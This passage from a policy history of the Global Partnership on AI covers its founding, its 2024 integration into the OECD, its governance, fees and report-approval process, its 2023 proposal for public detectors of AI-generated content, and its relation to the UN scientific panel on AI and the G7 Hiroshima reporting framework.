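| Members' duties | Follow the ten values and "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions | Support responsible AI in line with the OECD Recommendation, with no commitment on GPAI's conclusions |
| Host | None named | The OECD in Paris, with expert support centres in Montréal and Paris |

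In practice, the partnership's purpose and outputs differed less from the panel's than they appear to here. In 2021 GPAI still hoped to be a "global reference point" on specific issues, and its experts were to write annual reports and recommendations alongside their projects.

Kratsios credited Washington with the shift away from regulation and policy, the only change that the sources attribute to the Americans. It concerns the partnership's purpose and, less directly, its outputs. The working group on innovation and commercialisation may also have been an American gain, since Kratsios complained that the earlier plan had neglected commercialisation, but Canada may have wanted the group just as much. The chart of May 2019 already gave innovation as an example of a working group, and Canada had made commercialisation part of the Montréal centre's job in September 2019.

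The choice of the OECD as host fits Parker's objection about duplication, though no source describes it as an American demand. Macron had wanted the OECD involved since 2018 and announced the choice seven months before the Americans agreed to join, so it was not part of a late bargain. Canada and France may have hoped the choice would win Washington over.

The sources don't explain why the founders dropped the ten values in favour of the OECD Recommendation. Convenience is a likely reason, since every G7 country had already adopted the Recommendation and nobody had to negotiate a new text. The change added a separate principle on security and safety, which the draft had lacked, and removed the draft's explicit references to the free market and the freedom of the press.

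The sources also do not explain why the promise to "consider and advance" the experts' conclusions was dropped. American pressure is plausible, since the promise would have troubled a government that feared a policy-making body. But any of the fifteen founders could have objected to promising to advance conclusions it had not yet read.

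## GPAI's work and its integration with the OECD, 2020 to 2026

GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in its first four years, with Argentina, Brazil and Senegal among those that joined. Its experts worked on a wide range of subjects. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page lists reports dated 3 December 2024 on labelling political hate speech in India, combining pandemic models from different countries, cutting carbon emissions with AI and making governments' algorithms easier to inspect.

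### From a project to a law

One of GPAI's first projects, begun in 2020, was on social media governance. By 2023 its experts were also working on text and images made by generative AI. They argued that people judge a student's essay or a piece of professional advice differently if they know that a machine wrote it. They also argued that software that examines only the finished text would inevitably become less reliable as models came to write more like people, and that the companies that build the models were much better placed to make their output recognisable.

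The experts therefore proposed a legal condition for releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Any organisation developing one for public use would first have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting the model's output, then make that tool free to the public.

The experts did not specify a detection method. A company could hide a pattern, or watermark, in all its model's output, look for statistical traces that the model leaves anyway, or keep a private log of the output and search it for matches, as plagiarism software does. Paraphrasing programs can remove many text watermarks. The experts thought a log would be harder to evade, though they expected attackers to adapt to that too. They also wanted a single public tool that would query the main companies' detectors and combine the results.

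The experts saw their idea partly reflected in the European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act, which called for foundation models to be transparent that their content was machine-generated. They considered the wording too vague because it did not mention a working detector. The final Act is more specific, requiring providers under Article 50(2) to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The EU kept the Act's transparency duties when it postponed other parts that July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT. But the Act does not adopt the core of the GPAI proposal, which was to make a free public detector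 a condition of release.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to GPAI. The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, already required people who spread deepfakes to label them, and in 2023 several large AI companies promised to watermark audio and images. GPAI's experts probably helped shift attention from the people who spread synthetic content to the companies whose models produce it. The evidence for a direct link is the experts' own reading of the Parliament's amendment.

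### An unflattering assessment

*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, found "a dearth of useful outputs" from GPAI as a whole and attributed this to a disagreement about GPAI's purpose. The experts had joined believing that they would help make policy. Governments, including the American one and some large European ones, had insisted from the outset that officials should make policy, and they wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out. Meanwhile, the OECD and its own network of AI experts were producing work that governments could use, such as a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

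GPAI also had problems with funding and control. It had attracted members by keeping contributions small or voluntary, which left its budget uncertain and led to frequent staff turnover. The expert support centres in Montréal and Paris organised the substantive work, so other members felt that the two founders were in charge. Those members also had no easy way to pay for the work, because governments can rarely give money to another government's institute. The clearest success Brookings found was that GPAI had nearly doubled its membership at a bad time for international cooperation.

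The assessment is more a commentary than an evaluation. Brookings did not count GPAI's reports or find out who used them, dated the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, and plainly favoured the OECD. Still, one of the reform priorities GPAI's members set in 2024 was to make sure that its operations served the members, which suggests that the resentment about control was real.

Brookings also wrote that the Trump administration supported hosting GPAI at the OECD, suggested the OECD's principles as its foundation, and caused the change of name because it wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The first two claims fit Parker's complaint in 2019 that the new body would duplicate the OECD's work. Brookings says the name changed because the United States joined, but that can't be right, since the G7 leaders were already using the new name nine months earlier. American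 pressure during the negotiations before Biarritz could still explain the change.

### The end of the hosting agreement

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year but failed. The secretariat reported the failure, without giving a reason, in the concept note proposing the integration (GPAI, 2024). Members agreed to extend the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a lasting solution.

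A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024. It offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. On 7 March GPAI's executive council, the level below the ministers, chose the joint body. The secretariat then worked out the details at the members' request. It was already at the OECD and would stay there under this option, so it had a stake in the plan, although the members had made the choice themselves.

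The last steps were hurried. The executive council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement had two days left to run. On 3 and 4 July the ministers met in New Delhi and announced the integrated partnership. They kept the GPAI name but gave up the option of a separate organisation. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled that in December 2023 they had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

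### Who decides in the integrated partnership

The OECD (2024) announced that the partnership began with 44 countries, its own 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). The EU also takes part. Sixteen of the 44 had never joined GPAI, including Chile, the only guest at the 2019 Paris meeting still outside it.

A council of ministers normally meets once a year, at the chair's expense, to set the general direction. The main working body is the plenary, which meets at least twice a year. In GPAI's founding structure, "plenary" referred to the experts' annual meeting, but since 2024 it has referred to a meeting of governments. The plenary adopts the work programme and budget, admits new members and approves reports. A smaller steering group meets about once a month to prepare these decisions but does not make them.

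Business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and the expert support centres have seats at all three levels. The co-chairs of the experts' working groups also have seats, at least in the plenary and the steering group. All of these participants can speak, but only governments make decisions. People from outside government can now see more of what governments are doing, but they have less power over it than they had on the old steering committee, where they outnumbered officials by one.

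Governments decide by consensus, which protects small members and those outside the OECD but lets any one government hold up a report, a budget or a new member that all the others support. Under the old rules, two-thirds of the members could admit a country.

All members take part "on an equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. The concept note applied this to every discussion and decision, and the secretariat was arranging to recruit nationals of every member country. This equality is limited because the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure and its budget, though its members approve it, is ultimately part of the OECD's. India, which is not an OECD member, can therefore approve GPAI's spending plans but has no vote on the larger budget that pays for most of them.

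Countries outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year, compared with the EUR 54,000 that members had been contributing to GPAI's secretariat. The original six non-OECD countries would together pay EUR 120,000. Brookings estimated that running a new international body would cost five to seven million dollars a year, so the fees could cover only a small part of the work. Most of the money comes from OECD countries' regular contributions to the OECD. This gives GPAI the stable income it had lacked but makes it dependent on the OECD. Canada, France and Japan continue to fund the expert support centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo.

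### How a report gets published

The integration also merged GPAI's experts with the OECD's network. GPAI had four working groups and the OECD had six. By mid-2026 the combined community had more than 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Member governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to fill gaps in discipline, region or gender.

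The secretariat drafts an outline for each GPAI report with the relevant experts, in line with the work programme. The steering group and then the plenary comment on the outline. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts and takes it back to the plenary, which can ask for changes or approve it for release. The report appears with the GPAI and OECD logos only after the plenary approves it.

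The experts thus advise on a text that the secretariat writes and governments approve. The 2019 draft plan for the panel had left open who would adopt its reports, and the integrated partnership gave that role to governments. This resembles the IPCC's approval step, except that IPCC authors can defend their own text, while GPAI's experts depend on their working groups' co-chairs to object in the plenary.

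The effect on independence depends on the subject. Few governments would object to a survey of how companies use AI, but a proposal like the one on detection tools, which would have placed a new legal duty on AI companies, would now need the consent of every member, including any that opposes such duties. The experts may also drop an idea before it reaches the plenary if they expect a government to resist it.

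GPAI partly addressed this by creating a second, "affiliated" brand with its own logo, which experts can use for projects outside the official work programme. Experts send their plans to the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the project and the use of the brand. The plenary does not have to approve the result. In May 2026, CEIMIA, the expert support centre in Montréal, announced a workshop on tools for governing AI under a label of this kind (*Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026).

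The affiliated brand lets experts publish work that governments might not endorse, but GPAI's budget does not fund such work. The experts need their own money or a sponsor's, and the obvious sponsors, the expert support centres, depend on three governments. Members also have a right to comment, but GPAI did not specify what would happen if a government objected, so a determined one might be able to stop a project in practice.

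### New members and a new work plan

GPAI's council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea co-chaired the meeting. It produced a summary of the discussion, although in 2024 GPAI had expected its ministers to adopt a statement or declaration each year. The list in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* ends with the December 2024 meeting in Belgrade.

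The council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU. A new member has to adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy and would have struggled to accept the 2019 draft declaration's language on a free press and democratic institutions. Its admission is hard to reconcile with the democratic values that Kratsios invoked in 2020 to keep China out. Admission requires consensus, so no member can have insisted that Saudi Arabia meet that standard.

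Most projects highlighted in the GPAI (2026) summary are services for governments and companies. They include a database of national AI policies with new figures on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a policy toolkit designed with countries outside GPAI. Members also wanted studies of AI in agriculture and of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

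*Agentic AI in organisations* (OECD, 2026), published in September, is one product of the last item. The OECD interviewed organisations in several regions and sectors about how they develop, use and govern agentic AI, to give later policy discussions better evidence. It published the paper in its own AI series and listed GPAI among the keywords. Since the integration, the OECD's work and GPAI's have become hard to tell apart.

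### Washington and "global governance"

On the day GPAI's council met, Kratsios, now a White House adviser and head of the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold AI back, and he objected to "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Six years earlier, he had announced that the United States would join GPAI.

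In mid-2026 the OECD still listed the United States as a member of GPAI. This is easier to reconcile with Kratsios's position than it sounds, because GPAI makes no binding rules and the American government can block any report it dislikes. Kratsios had singled out the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, not GPAI. The United States also pays for GPAI through its ordinary OECD contributions, so staying in takes little effort and is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

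### The UN takes up the IPCC model

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, a forum for all member states, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is much closer than GPAI to the idea Macron put forward in 2018, and AFP reported that it aims to be to AI what the IPCC is to global warming. The panel's secretariat includes staff from UNESCO, which Macron had wanted to back such a body, and from the ITU, which had promoted its own AI summit at the 2019 Paris meeting.

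The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial and other interests. The UN Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 applicants, taking no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March they elected Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher in Montréal, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

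According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel is to assess existing research every year and inform policy without prescribing it, much as the IPCC does. Its first report was due at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

The UN panel gives its experts far more freedom than GPAI does, because its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", whereas GPAI's reports need every member government's consent. This makes the panel freer than even the IPCC. Unlike GPAI, the forum the panel reports to includes China.

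The panel and GPAI can complement each other for governments, since the panel assesses what researchers know and GPAI mostly supplies tools and policy comparisons. Some of the same countries are prominent in both. Korea was GPAI's co-chair in February 2026, and in October The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported that the country's UN ambassador would help lead the UN Dialogue.

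### Back in Paris

When the G7's digital ministers met in Paris again on 29 May 2026, they mentioned GPAI once in their declaration, as the channel through which the OECD supports the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (G7, 2026). That process, which Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the framework, those organisations publish reports on how they apply the code.

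The ministers relied on bodies other than GPAI for most of their other work on AI. They planned talks involving the OECD and a network of AI evaluation bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare, and they worked with the OECD on a tool to help small companies prepare for AI. They also noted a French paper on agentic AI led by Inria, the institute that hosts GPAI's Paris centre, but didn't connect it to GPAI. France was developing an open-source "meta-detector" that combines several detectors of AI-generated content, much like the public tool GPAI's experts had proposed in 2023. The ministers didn't credit GPAI with the idea, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove a connection.

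The reporting framework is nevertheless substantive work, and its results are easier to measure than those of most GPAI projects. The OECD released a simpler version alongside the ministers' meeting, with more tick-box questions so that readers can compare companies' answers. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 published in all of 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November. The reports cover topics such as how companies identify risks, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. Participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices, so the reports are better evidence of what companies are willing to disclose than of how safe their systems are. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027.
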